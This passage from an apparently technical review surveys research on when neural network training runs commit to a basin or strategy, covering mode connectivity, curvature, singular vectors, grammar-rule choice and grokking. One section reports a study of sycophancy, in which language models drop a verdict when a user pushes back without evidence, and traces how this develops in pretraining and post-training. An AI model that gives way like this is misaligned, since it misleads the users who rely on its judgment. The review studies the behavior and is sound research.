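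Kwok and colleagues checked this by recording the distance and the barrier between copies of ResNet-20 throughout training. Both started out negligible and kept growing, but not exponentially. The curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable.

The measurements rule out exponential growth over a whole run, but probably not a short burst of it. If every gap grew by the same factor, a perturbation a thousand times larger would still produce a gap a thousand times larger at the end. In the ResNet-50 table the final gap was only a few percent larger, so something must have amplified the small perturbations far more than the large ones. A short burst of exponential growth that soon levelled off would do this, and would be hard to see on a curve that covers 25,000 steps. The one-bit change made by Summers and Dinneen, which led to a 10-point difference in accuracy within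 three epochs, also suggests very rapid early growth.

Others have reported chaos in the strict sense. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, connected it to the curvature of the loss and proposed a modified version of SGD on that basis. *Leveraging chaos in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a positive Lyapunov exponent for networks trained on MNIST within a range of learning rates, the same range in which they reached an acceptable accuracy fastest. Whether training is chaotic may therefore depend on the learning rate and on how soon after the perturbation one measures.

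Distance isn't a reliable substitute for the barrier either. The barrier rose steeply and regularly with the final distance between copies in the ResNets, but the two were almost unrelated in the fine-tuned BERTs. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the relationship may hold only in smaller models. The data in their appendix are evidence against this, because the relationship was weak in the vision transformers but fairly clear in OLMo-1B, the largest model they tested.

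## 2020–2026: Explanations of what picks the basin and what keeps a run in it

ResNet-20 settles on a basin within about five passes through its training data. The splitting and perturbation experiments show when this happens but not why it happens so early. It's also unclear why a run then stays in its basin. SGD noise keeps moving the weights for tens of thousands of steps after that, and curved paths of low loss lead to other basins, yet copies split after the network settles stay linearly connected. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most address only one of these two questions.

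### Training becomes closer to linear

If a network's outputs depended linearly on its weights, the usual losses would have a single basin, so runs could not end in different basins. Real networks aren't linear in their weights, but one might behave almost linearly after some point in training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how soon this happens.

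They used the neural tangent kernel, which describes how learning from one example changes the network's output on another. Let J(x) be the list of derivatives of the output on x with respect to every weight. The kernel is

$$\kappa(x, x') = J(x)\,J(x')^{\top}.$$

The two-unit network with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives J(1) = (1, 1, 0, 0), J(2) = (2, 2, 0, 0) and J(−1) = (0, 0, 1, 1), so κ(1, 2) is 4 and κ(1, −1) is 0. A small training step on x = 1 therefore also changes the output at x = 2 but not at x = −1. If the kernel stays constant during training, the network learns exactly as its linear approximation would. If the kernel changes, so does the effect that training on one example has on the outputs for others.

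Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel in ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ran instability analysis on the same networks. The error barrier and the kernel's rate of change fell together. After two or three epochs, the barrier was near zero and the kernel was changing at a low, steady rate. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so drops in the learning rate didn't cause it.

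They also tested linearity directly by training a network normally up to a chosen epoch, replacing it with its linear approximation at that point, and training the approximation. Approximations taken after three or four epochs had at most a third of the error of one taken at initialization. But only those taken after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched the fully trained network.

Linearity therefore doesn't explain a long stretch of training. By epoch 3 the copies already reach the same basin, but for at least 27 more epochs the network still learns things that its linear approximation can't. The timing matched more closely at a very low learning rate, where the advantage of nonlinear training disappeared at about the same time as the barrier. Perhaps the network is nearly linear close to its current weights by then, but ordinary training steps are large enough to move it out of that region.

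The evidence is also only a correlation, and many things change quickly at the start of training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis's doctoral thesis, looks for a matching change in the shape of the loss. In one test, the loss halfway between two possible SGD updates from the same point was nearly always below the average of the losses at the two updates. This was true from the beginning of training and didn't change at the point where copies became connected, which counts against the simple idea that a run enters a bowl-shaped region at lock-in. The 2025 perturbation experiments don't show a sharp transition either, since the networks became steadily less sensitive throughout training.

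Fort and colleagues found that copies in the same basin gave more similar answers on test images than copies in different basins. Frankle and colleagues had found no such difference for full-size ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. The reason for the conflict is unclear.

### The break-even point

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, studied the curvature of the loss instead. When the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

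Their model assumes that curvature rises early in training until it reaches this limit. Training then becomes unstable in the steepest direction, which pushes the run back towards flatter ground, so the curvature can't rise much further. The break-even point is the step at which the run first reaches the limit. With batches of B examples out of N, this happens when

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^2 + s^2\,\frac{\eta^2 (N - B)}{B(N - 1)} = 1,$$

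where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction and s² is the variance of that curvature between training examples.

If a batch contains the whole training set, the second term is zero and the limit is λ = 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for 0.01. Smaller batches lower the limit. For example, if s is four times λ, batches of 16 from a large training set halve it.

The prediction works well for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network's highest curvature was 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 211.17 with a learning rate of 0.01. Both are slightly above the predicted ceiling of 2/η, but the eightfold difference between them is close to the tenfold difference in the model. The peak came early, at about 60 percent training accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate lowered the peak variation in the gradient between batches,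 including for BERT on MNLI and a DenseNet on ImageNet. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that gradient descent on neural networks typically operates at this curvature limit, which they named the edge of stability.

The learning rate and batch size help determine what kind of region a run reaches, but they can't determine the specific region, because two copies split at step 0 have the same settings and can still end in different basins. The main experiments didn't interpolate between networks, so any link to lock-in is an inference.

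The timing doesn't fit well either. In the model, a higher learning rate makes the break-even point come earlier. If lock-in followed from the break-even point, a higher learning rate should make copies connect more easily, but Altıntaş and colleagues found that a higher rate tends to create barriers. The break-even point may be more useful for explaining why the early part of a run is so sensitive, since small gaps between copies grow while the curvature is above the limit.

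### Shared singular vectors

Yunis's own explanation of lock-in concerns the weight matrices. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Each part detects one pattern, v, in the layer's input and adds another pattern, u, to the layer's output, with strength σ. The patterns are called singular vectors and the strengths singular values.

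Earlier theory had shown that, under certain conditions, the strong parts of networks without nonlinearities grow faster than the weak ones. Yunis found the same tendency in ordinary networks, where the patterns of the strongest parts settled well before training ended. This suggests that early lock-in happens because copies that split after the strongest patterns have settled will keep them, while copies that split earlier may develop different ones.

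It would also explain why the blends work. Suppose one network's matrix is 10P + Q and the other's is 10P + R, where P, Q and R are unrelated patterns of equal size. The midpoint is 10P + 0.5Q + 0.5R, which keeps the strongest part, 10P, at full strength. If the strongest parts differ, say 10P in one network and 10S in the other, the midpoint contains 5P + 5S. Each layer then halves each network's main signal, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten layers.

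Yunis tested this on four tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images with a VGG-16, generating digits, recognizing speech, and predicting text with a 12-layer transformer. He split runs into branches at various points in the first five epochs and compared the branches at the end of training. Later splits led to lower barriers between branches and more agreement between their top singular vectors. Only a few vectors per matrix agreed and the rest were almost unrelated, which would explain how connected networks can be so far apart in weight space. Branches from different initializations had barriers and little agreement, even when they split at the same epoch and saw the same data order, so the shared vectors don't come from the data and the network's design alone.

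To get closer to a cause, Yunis added random noise to the weights at epoch 4, when copies would normally end up connected. The noise ranged from 10 to 250 percent of the weights' size. As it increased, the barrier returned and the agreement between top singular vectors disappeared.

The noise went into nearly all the weights (all but the output layer and, in the transformer, the input layer), although the thesis presents it as a disturbance of the parts that will become the strongest. It also disturbed the weak parts, and by more in proportion to their size. The experiment shows that a large disturbance destroys both connectivity and agreement. This could be because connectivity depends on the shared vectors, or because connectivity and agreement both depend on something else that the noise disrupted. A better test would add noise of the same size to only the strongest parts in one set of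 runs and only the remaining parts in another. The thesis doesn't claim to explain fully why copies become connected.

The very wide networks of Ito and colleagues are a likely exception. Their working neurons hardly overlapped, so their top singular vectors presumably didn't match, yet averaging their weights lowered accuracy only slightly. The account could still hold for networks of ordinary width.

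The same account may help explain lottery tickets. Yunis pruned a VGG-16 to 5 percent of its weights, keeping those that were largest at the end of training. This preserved many more of the top singular vectors than randomly removing the same share of each layer. Rewinding might therefore work because the patterns the pruned network needs have already begun to form by the rewind point.

Another experiment in the thesis links the singular vectors to generalization strategies. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either one alone predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on these images normally use only the digit, which is easier to recognize. Yunis trained a small fully connected network, recorded the three strongest input patterns in each weight matrix except the last, and trained a new network that couldn't use them. He repeated this for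 up to 50 rounds, adding to the forbidden patterns each time.

In the first rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class caused an error nearly every time, while swapping the photograph had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors on more than 60 percent of the images, because blocking the strongest patterns had forced the network to use a different strategy.

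If the top singular vectors carry the strategy, connected copies that share them should mostly share the strategy too. Nobody has tested this, and Yunis didn't measure barriers between the networks in this experiment. When he tried the method on a larger image network, it didn't produce better features than ordinary retraining.

### Barriers without a rise in loss

A run stays in its basin even when low-loss paths lead out of it. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue that this happens because noise pushes the run away from parts of those paths where the loss rises steeply on either side.

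Their toy model is a valley with a perfectly level floor:

$$V(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(y)\, x^2.$$

The floor runs along x = 0, and g(y) is the curvature of the walls at position y. Without noise, a ball on the floor would stay wherever it was. Noise changes this in three steps:

1. Random kicks keep moving the ball up the walls. At noise level T, the average of x² is T/g(y), so the ball strays less where the walls are steep.
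2. Whenever the ball is off the floor, the slope also pushes it along the valley, with a force of −½g′(y)x².
3. Putting in the average of x² gives an average force of

$$F(y) = -\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}.$$

The force always points towards the wider part of the valley. Di Carlo and colleagues give a force twice as large, apparently because they dropped the ½ when differentiating, but its direction is the same. They call the force entropic, a term from physics, because it comes from the noise and not from a slope in the valley floor.

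After a long time, the chance of finding the ball at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). If the walls at one point are four times as curved as elsewhere, the ball is half as likely to be there. The barrier can be much stronger in a network, which has many steep directions. If the curvature quadrupled in 20 independent directions at once, the chance would fall by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

Real networks have such narrow passages. Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and connected the trained networks using the chain method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss along the path was no higher than at the ends, and often lower, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends.

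They then placed a network partway along a path and trained it with SGD, moving it back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. It drifted to the nearer end, even though the loss was slightly higher there. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the model predicts if T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. But the time to return grew roughly exponentially with batch size, whereas the toy model predicts that it would grow in proportion.

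Without the regular corrections, the network drifted off the path. So the experiment shows that a force acts along the path, but not that an unconstrained run would return to the same solution.

### Curvature between copies of one run

Di Carlo and colleagues repeated instability analysis to find out when these barriers matter, measuring curvature as well as loss. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. For each measure, they divided the highest value on the line between two finished copies by the lowest.

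When the copies split early, the loss varied more along the line than the curvature did. When they split later, the loss barrier disappeared but a bump in curvature remained. The results were similar for ResNet-110. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that loss barriers guide a run into a basin early in training, and that entropic barriers matter more later, when they confine the run to one part of that basin.

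SGD would meet higher curvature on the way to the better blends that Yunis and colleagues reported in 2022, which may explain why it doesn't find them.

The evidence about timing is weaker than the evidence for the force. A ratio of losses and a ratio of curvatures have no common scale, so the point where one overtakes the other doesn't show which has more effect on training. Di Carlo and colleagues also measured the drift only on the curved paths, not between these copies. "Later" refers to the epoch at which the copies split. The force itself should be weak late in a run, because their standard schedule cuts the learning rate fivefold four times, so it ends 625 times lower than it started. A run may then stay where it is just because its steps are tiny.

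Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods examine only some of the low-loss paths, and that others might have no rise in curvature. If these rises do confine runs, a run could still become committed to one part of a basin after reaching it, and two copies could settle permanently in different parts even with no loss barrier between them. The paper also suggests that entropic barriers might keep SGD away from overfitted solutions, but leaves that for future work.

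### Where the explanations conflict

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, started from the terrain and worked out what shape it must have for copies to be linearly connected in some cases and not in others. They describe it as a mountainside with ridges, and add a theoretical analysis of the barrier's height. The analysis also predicts what happens when one interpolates only a single layer. The image fits the splitting experiments, since copies that separate on top of a ridge can descend on opposite sides, while copies that separate lower down can't. But a description of the terrain doesn't by itself explain why training should leave the ridge in its first few percent. The other accounts offer reasons, and they can be tested against one another:

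| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear training | Copies connect once the kernel stops changing quickly | The two coincide, but training isn't yet linear at normal learning rates |
| Break-even point | Learning rate and batch size limit the curvature a run reaches | Good, but with no test of connectivity |
| Shared singular vectors | Disturbing only the strongest parts breaks the connection | Strong correlation; the noise test affected all parts |
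| Entropic confinement | Runs drift away from high curvature even where the loss is flat | Seen on constructed paths, not in free training |

The linear and entropic accounts are hard to combine in their purest forms. If a network is linear in its weights and trains on squared error, the curvature is the same everywhere, so an entropic barrier is impossible. The usual loss for classifiers lets the curvature vary somewhat, and the kernel never completely stops changing. Still, the closer late training is to linear, the less it allows for the bumps in curvature that Di Carlo and colleagues measured.

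Noise also has opposite effects in different experiments. Hepburn and colleagues could often remove a barrier by training with larger batches or a lower learning rate, so noise seems to drive copies apart. In the entropic account, noise confines a run. Both could be true if noise scatters the copies before lock-in and holds each in place afterwards. One could check this by giving every run the same noise up to lock-in, varying it afterwards, and measuring how far the copies move.

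Nearly all the direct evidence comes from small image networks. Fort and colleagues and Di Carlo and colleagues used only image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jastrzębski and colleagues included BERT but didn't test whether its copies were connected. Yunis tested connectivity in a transformer language model trained on Wikipedia text. The model's design was based on the 160-million-weight version of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. He also followed the singular values of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights and saw broadly similar growth in the strongest parts. But he had no split copies of those models, so he couldn't check whether connected copies share those parts at that scale.

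## 2024–2026: When language models settle on a strategy

Researchers can also look for commitment in a model's behavior, without measuring barriers. They save checkpoints during training, test each one on a diagnostic set, and see when the answers stop changing. Since 2024 they have done this with many language models, most of them small, and have found no single point at which models commit. Some behaviors appear in the first few percent of training and persist, some change in the final stage, and some runs never settle on a rule.

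Tracking a model's answers doesn't quite show whether it is locked into a strategy, because it can follow one rule for a long time even though a different data order could still have moved it towards another.

### Two grammar rules for one training set

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into yes/no questions. English does this by moving an auxiliary, a helper verb such as "does", to the front. A model can learn to move the first auxiliary it meets (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one):

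| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

All the training questions were of the first kind, so both rules fit them perfectly. The out-of-distribution test used the second kind, on which the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent and the linear rule scores 0. The models had six layers and a 72-word vocabulary and trained for 300,000 steps. Qin and colleagues ran every experiment with the same 50 random seeds.

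Every model reached 100 percent accuracy on ordinary questions. Their answers to the second kind depended on a side task, in which the model repeats a statement. Some of these statements could be center-embedded, meaning that another clause interrupts the main one, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing". Without the side task, or when the extra clauses in the repeated statements all came at the end, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule. When all the repeated statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule.

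Qin and colleagues explain this by what a model needs to predict the next word. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet", but the subject is "keys", so a model that relies on neighbouring words will often choose the wrong verb form. Tracking clauses works better, and the model then applies the same method to questions. A second task, changing past tense to present, gave a similar result. When 5 percent of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds did worse than guessing on new sentences of the simpler type. When the share was 50 percent, most seeds succeeded on both types.

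### Runs that never settle

The choice of training sentences therefore largely determines which rule wins, but chance matters when the sentences are mixed. Qin and colleagues built five training sets, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to repeat, and varied the share of center-embedded statements. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were steady in every run. In some runs, though, out-of-distribution accuracy kept swinging up and down. To measure the swings, they tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and computed the total variation,

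$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left| \text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1} \right|,$$

where $\text{Acc}_t$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. A run whose accuracy changes by 30 points between every two checkpoints has a total variation of 0.3, and a run whose accuracy never changes has 0.

All the runs with low total variation ended at either 0 or 100 percent, so they had adopted one rule completely. When 10 percent of the repeated statements favoured the linear rule, some of these steady runs ended at 0 percent and others at 100. The more a run oscillated, the further it tended to finish from either value. Some seeds failed to settle regardless of the mix.

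Part of that pattern is expected, because an oscillating run will usually be at an intermediate value at its last checkpoint. The informative part is that no steady run ended at, say, 50 percent. But total variation measures how much a run goes back and forth, so a low value doesn't show that the run settled on its rule early. A run that follows the linear rule for 280,000 steps and then switches once to the hierarchical one has a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007, and so counts as very steady.

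Models don't always learn a general rule in steady runs either. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different sentence structures among the center-embedded statements. With fewer than 5, training was steady but the models memorized, applying the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen in training and failing on others. With 5 to 20, runs oscillated, and with 50 or more, the models reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. The same three patterns appeared with training sets that favoured the linear rule.

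The BERT models of 2022 may have been in a similar middle zone. About 11 percent of the MNLI training pairs that bear on the lexical-overlap heuristic contradict it, and this kind of mixed signal made Qin and colleagues' runs differ. The comparison is loose, since the mix in MNLI is within the task itself and theirs was in a side task.

An oscillating run's training loss stays low throughout, so in weight space the run could be crossing between basins or moving around inside one. The second seems more likely to me, because image networks stay linearly connected while their weights move a long way. Interpolating between a high-scoring and a low-scoring checkpoint of the same run would test this and take little compute.

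### Clusters of outcomes near a threshold

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that many of these jumps come from training only one model at each size. Suppose a training run either learns a task and scores 80 percent or fails and scores 0. If the chance of success rises from 30 percent at one size to 60 percent at the next, the average score rises from 24 to 48 percent. Someone who trains one model of each size may well see a leap from 0 to 80.

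They tested this by training many copies that differed only in their random seeds:

| Task | Runs per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 | Success and failure form separate groups once models have 3 layers, or 2 attention heads per layer |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | Two groups when 10% of the training data are exam questions; one group above 20% |
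| Forming questions, as above | 80 | With 3 layers, one group around 70%; with 6 layers, most runs at 100% and some at 0% |

The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so they aren't caused by accuracy's cutoff between right and wrong answers, which can turn small differences into large ones. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the Qwen models had a single smooth peak. As with BERT, runs that performed similarly on data like their training data differed on other kinds of data.

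The Qwen result is less relevant to strategies than it first appears. Pretraining 80 language models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained one, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text and exam questions. The failing group scored near 0, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because those models lacked the skill of answering in the required format, not because they followed a different rule. The random new layers may also have helped to create the groups. The two clusters of BERTs nearly vanished when the new output layer was trained first, and the same step might well have shrunk the gap here.

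A larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, had no failing group on the same data mix. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but they also trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two.

These experiments compare runs at the end of training, so they can't show when each run's result became settled. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needs. A run in the failing group may therefore only need more training.

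### Brackets, heuristics and attention heads

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets and examined the internals of models that had learned different rules. One rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the first accepts "())(". The researchers reserved strings like this last one for the out-of-distribution test.

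All 270 models got at least 99 percent of ordinary strings right. On the test strings, most fell into a counting group or a nesting group. A small third group accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. That heuristic would fail on half of the negative training examples, so these models must have used something better on ordinary strings and the heuristic only on unfamiliar ones.

The third group is also evidence about when a model settles on a rule. Its members all had one layer and no weight decay. Other one-layer models without weight decay ended up counting, but many went through periods when their out-of-distribution accuracy matched the first-bracket heuristic, even though they already classified ordinary strings almost perfectly. So a model can change its rule after its accuracy on ordinary strings has levelled off, with no change in the data. Li and colleagues suspect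 that the heuristic is left over from early training, when the model still needed it, and that weight decay normally removes it.

These models differed partly by chance and partly because Li and colleagues deliberately varied depth, the number of attention heads and weight decay. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed.

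Li and colleagues then asked whether a model's attention on ordinary strings could predict which rule it would follow on unusual ones. Some attention heads consistently distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule. Path-dependence researchers wanted to make this kind of prediction from half-trained models, but Li and colleagues made it from finished ones.

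The heads predicted a model's rule better than they explained it. Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly and retested the models. Models with one type of head got worse at the nesting rule, as expected. Models with the other, much more common type got better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, so testing on those alone would have missed nearly all of these effects. In 79 further models, trained on the question task, a similar kind of head again predicted the hierarchical rule, but removing its attention pattern made almost no difference.

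### The missing link to basins

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) combine these results in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on the science of training. They write that near the threshold at which an ability appears, training runs cluster by behavior, and each cluster corresponds to a different basin and a different internal mechanism. They cite Zhao and colleagues for the clusters, Juneja and colleagues for the basins, and Li and colleagues for the mechanisms.

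The three studies used different sets of models. The basins were found in fine-tuned BERTs, which were nowhere near a size threshold, and the mechanisms in bracket classifiers. The main analyses by Zhao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues use accuracy, loss and attention, not barriers. The claim that each cluster has its own basin therefore still depends on the BERT study, where the basin explained only part of the variation in behavior and did so clearly on only one task. The combined picture may be right, but the studies are not three confirmations of one finding. Naomi Saphra is an author of the position paper, the three studies it combines and the grammar study, so a test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another from the same group.

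Barriers between Zhao and colleagues' addition models would be hard to interpret, because the models start from different random weights and such pairs usually have a barrier whatever they learn. The Qwen copies would be a better choice because they share all their pretrained weights except those in the replaced layers.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and some add reinforcement learning. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) traced sycophancy through all these stages. A sycophantic model tends to give way to a user who offers an opinion or an objection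 but no new evidence.

They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 openly released models, 504 of them from pretraining. Each trial went as follows:

1. The model reads a short first-person story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is allergic to nuts.
2. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", and run the trial with both.
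3. The user then states the opposite opinion, questions the answer, or says something neutral.
4. The model gives a second verdict.

Writing the first verdict for the model gives every checkpoint the same position to defend. The neutral reply provides a baseline, because weak models also drop a verdict for no reason. Near the end of ordinary pretraining, OLMo-3 7B dropped its verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral reply, so only the increase above that level counts as giving way.

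An opposing opinion already swayed most of the models before post-training. When the developers of OLMo-3 7B began to include instructions and answers in the late pretraining data, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. K2-Horizon 3.7B showed the effect from its first available checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the effect was small until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 models, post-training changed the effect by a median of 0.11, increasing it in some and decreasing it in others.

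Which stories a model gave way on was a different matter. For each checkpoint, Huang and Cai recorded the effect of pressure on each of 240 stories, which they call the item map. They first predicted the finished model's map from how the earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure, then added the checkpoint's own map and measured the improvement on stories held out from the fit:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}(\text{profile} + \text{map})}{\text{SSE}(\text{profile})}.$$

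SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors, and the profile is the behavior without pressure. If SSE is 100 with the profile alone and 90 with the map added, I is 0.1.

Of 405 comparisons between a pretraining checkpoint and a finished model, 403 had a value below 0.1. The value rose sharply during post-training. On the OLMo-3 7B route to the Think model, it was 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.91 after DPO. On the route to the Instruct model, it was 0.53 and 0.92 after the same two stages.

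Models from one base can end up quite different. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both come from Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 percent for Hermes-3, but only from 49 to 60 percent for Meta's model. The OLMo-3 Instruct model starts from the Think model's supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, yet later checkpoints from one model's training predicted little of the other model's map. This is almost a splitting experiment in which the two models separate after pretraining and one round of fine-tuning.

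This comparison differs from instability analysis because the two branches train on different data with different methods. Lock-in concerns ordinary randomness, such as the order of the data, so a run that is unaffected by reshuffling can still respond to new data. The sycophancy results therefore show that a pattern of behavior measured during pretraining can be a poor guide to the finished model, but they don't show that pretraining left the choice of basin open.

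"Poor guide" needs qualifying because the value I excludes whatever the model's behavior without pressure can predict. Within a single model, that behavior accounts for a median of 71 percent of the differences between moral stories under one kind of pressure. A linear readout of the base model's internal activity also improved the predictions, by 0.07 for the OLMo-3 7B models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B models. Some information about the final model's behavior was present earlier, but the earlier model's answers under pressure didn't reveal it.

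Five versions of OLMo-3 7B were exceptions. They went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning, and for these the base model's map gave values from 0.33 to 0.94. So pretraining leaves a pattern that can survive reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning probably overwrites it in the other models. Huang and Cai can't isolate the cause, because the data, the training method and the length of training change together between stages. They also had no repeated runs of the same recipe, so it's unknown how much of each map is due to chance.

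Because the map forms late, an auditor can better predict which stories a model is sensitive to from its own DPO checkpoint than from a differently trained model with the same base. Huang and Cai listed the 48 stories on which Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list made from its DPO checkpoint matched about 90 percent of them, while a list from a differently trained model with the same base matched about half.

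### Early method, late layout

A model can also settle on a method early but keep changing which parts of the network carry it out. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave language models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", and asked what one of the people eats. A model could look up the fact by the person's name or by the fact's position in the list.

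To tell which, Zhou recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered and measured how that activity changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. He then reversed the order of the facts and repeated the measurement. The two changes should point in the same direction (a cosine near 1) if the model represents the question by name, and in opposite directions (a cosine near −1) if it uses the order of mention.

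In OLMo-2-7B, the cosine was 0.98 after 5 billion tokens of pretraining and −0.61 after 42 billion. The model therefore switched to order of mention within about the first 1 percent of the 3.9 trillion tokens it was trained on by a late checkpoint. After 42 billion tokens it still answered only half of the questions correctly, so it had switched to the new method before that method worked well.

The layout of the layers took far longer to settle. Zhou tested each layer by altering its activity with a direction computed from other lists, or by replacing its activity with activity from another list. In the released model, one run of layers responds to a signal for "the second fact" that is shared across lists. The next run holds the position in a form that transfers only when the whole activity is replaced, and the last layers hold the answer. Layers of the first type appeared at 42 billion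 training tokens, but were missing at 105 billion and again at 3.9 trillion. All three types first appeared together at 839 billion tokens, and only the released model had them in one unbroken sequence.

Some of this coming and going may be an artifact of the cut-offs, since a layer counts as the first type only if the alteration works in at least 10 percent of cases. The released model had also been through a final stage of training on different data, which may have tidied up the layers. And Zhou followed only one run, through ten checkpoints. Still, the result is useful to anyone inspecting a half-trained model, because it shows that the right method can appear early but may not stay in the same place.

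### Grokking

Grokking, the best-known late change of strategy, needs no new data. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network trained on small arithmetic tasks first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, and then, long after its training accuracy is perfect, learns a rule that works on both. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found a related change, structural grokking, in which transformers that had followed the linear grammar rule switched to the hierarchical one after their ordinary accuracy had levelled off. Qin and colleagues attribute such delays to competition between parts of the training data, and when they removed the competition, their models settled on one rule directly. Grokking clearly shows that a network doesn't always keep the first solution it finds, but it is weaker evidence against early lock-in, because the switch could be inevitable. If every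 copy of a memorizing network later found the same rule, its final strategy would already have been settled, even though a test halfway through training would have shown a different one.

### Four seeds that look alike

There is also evidence that separate runs develop in much the same way. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 million weights, 2 layers and 16 attention heads for about 50,000 steps on a broad collection of text. They did this four times, with different starting weights and data orders.

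For each head and each token in its context, they estimated a susceptibility, which roughly measures whether small changes to the head's weights that hurt the model overall also make it worse at predicting that token. If so, the head probably helps with that prediction. Each token thus gets a list of 16 numbers, one per head, and UMAP, a standard method for plotting such lists in two dimensions, places tokens with similar lists close together.

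The resulting picture is long and thin, with separate bands for the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numbers and so on. During training, the bands separated, one side thickened as the model learned to continue repeated patterns, and a fin of spaces and line breaks grew out of the main shape. Wang and colleagues call the overall structure and its development "remarkably similar" across the four seeds.

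As with induction heads, the similarity is little evidence about cases where two rules fit the data equally well. Most text in an ordinary collection has no such ambiguity, and the picture was not designed to reveal one. The long, thin shape is also easy to reproduce, because a single direction accounts for 95 percent of the variation at the end of training. A sample of four seeds could easily leave out a rarer outcome like the smaller cluster of BERTs.

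### An experiment on barriers and behavior together

None of the main experiments in these studies split a language model's pretraining at several steps and then measured both the barriers between the copies and their out-of-distribution behavior. David Yunis split his transformer's training at several steps, but he compared the branches by their barriers and singular vectors. Huang and Cai had branches that behaved differently, but they didn't study the paths between the branches' weights.

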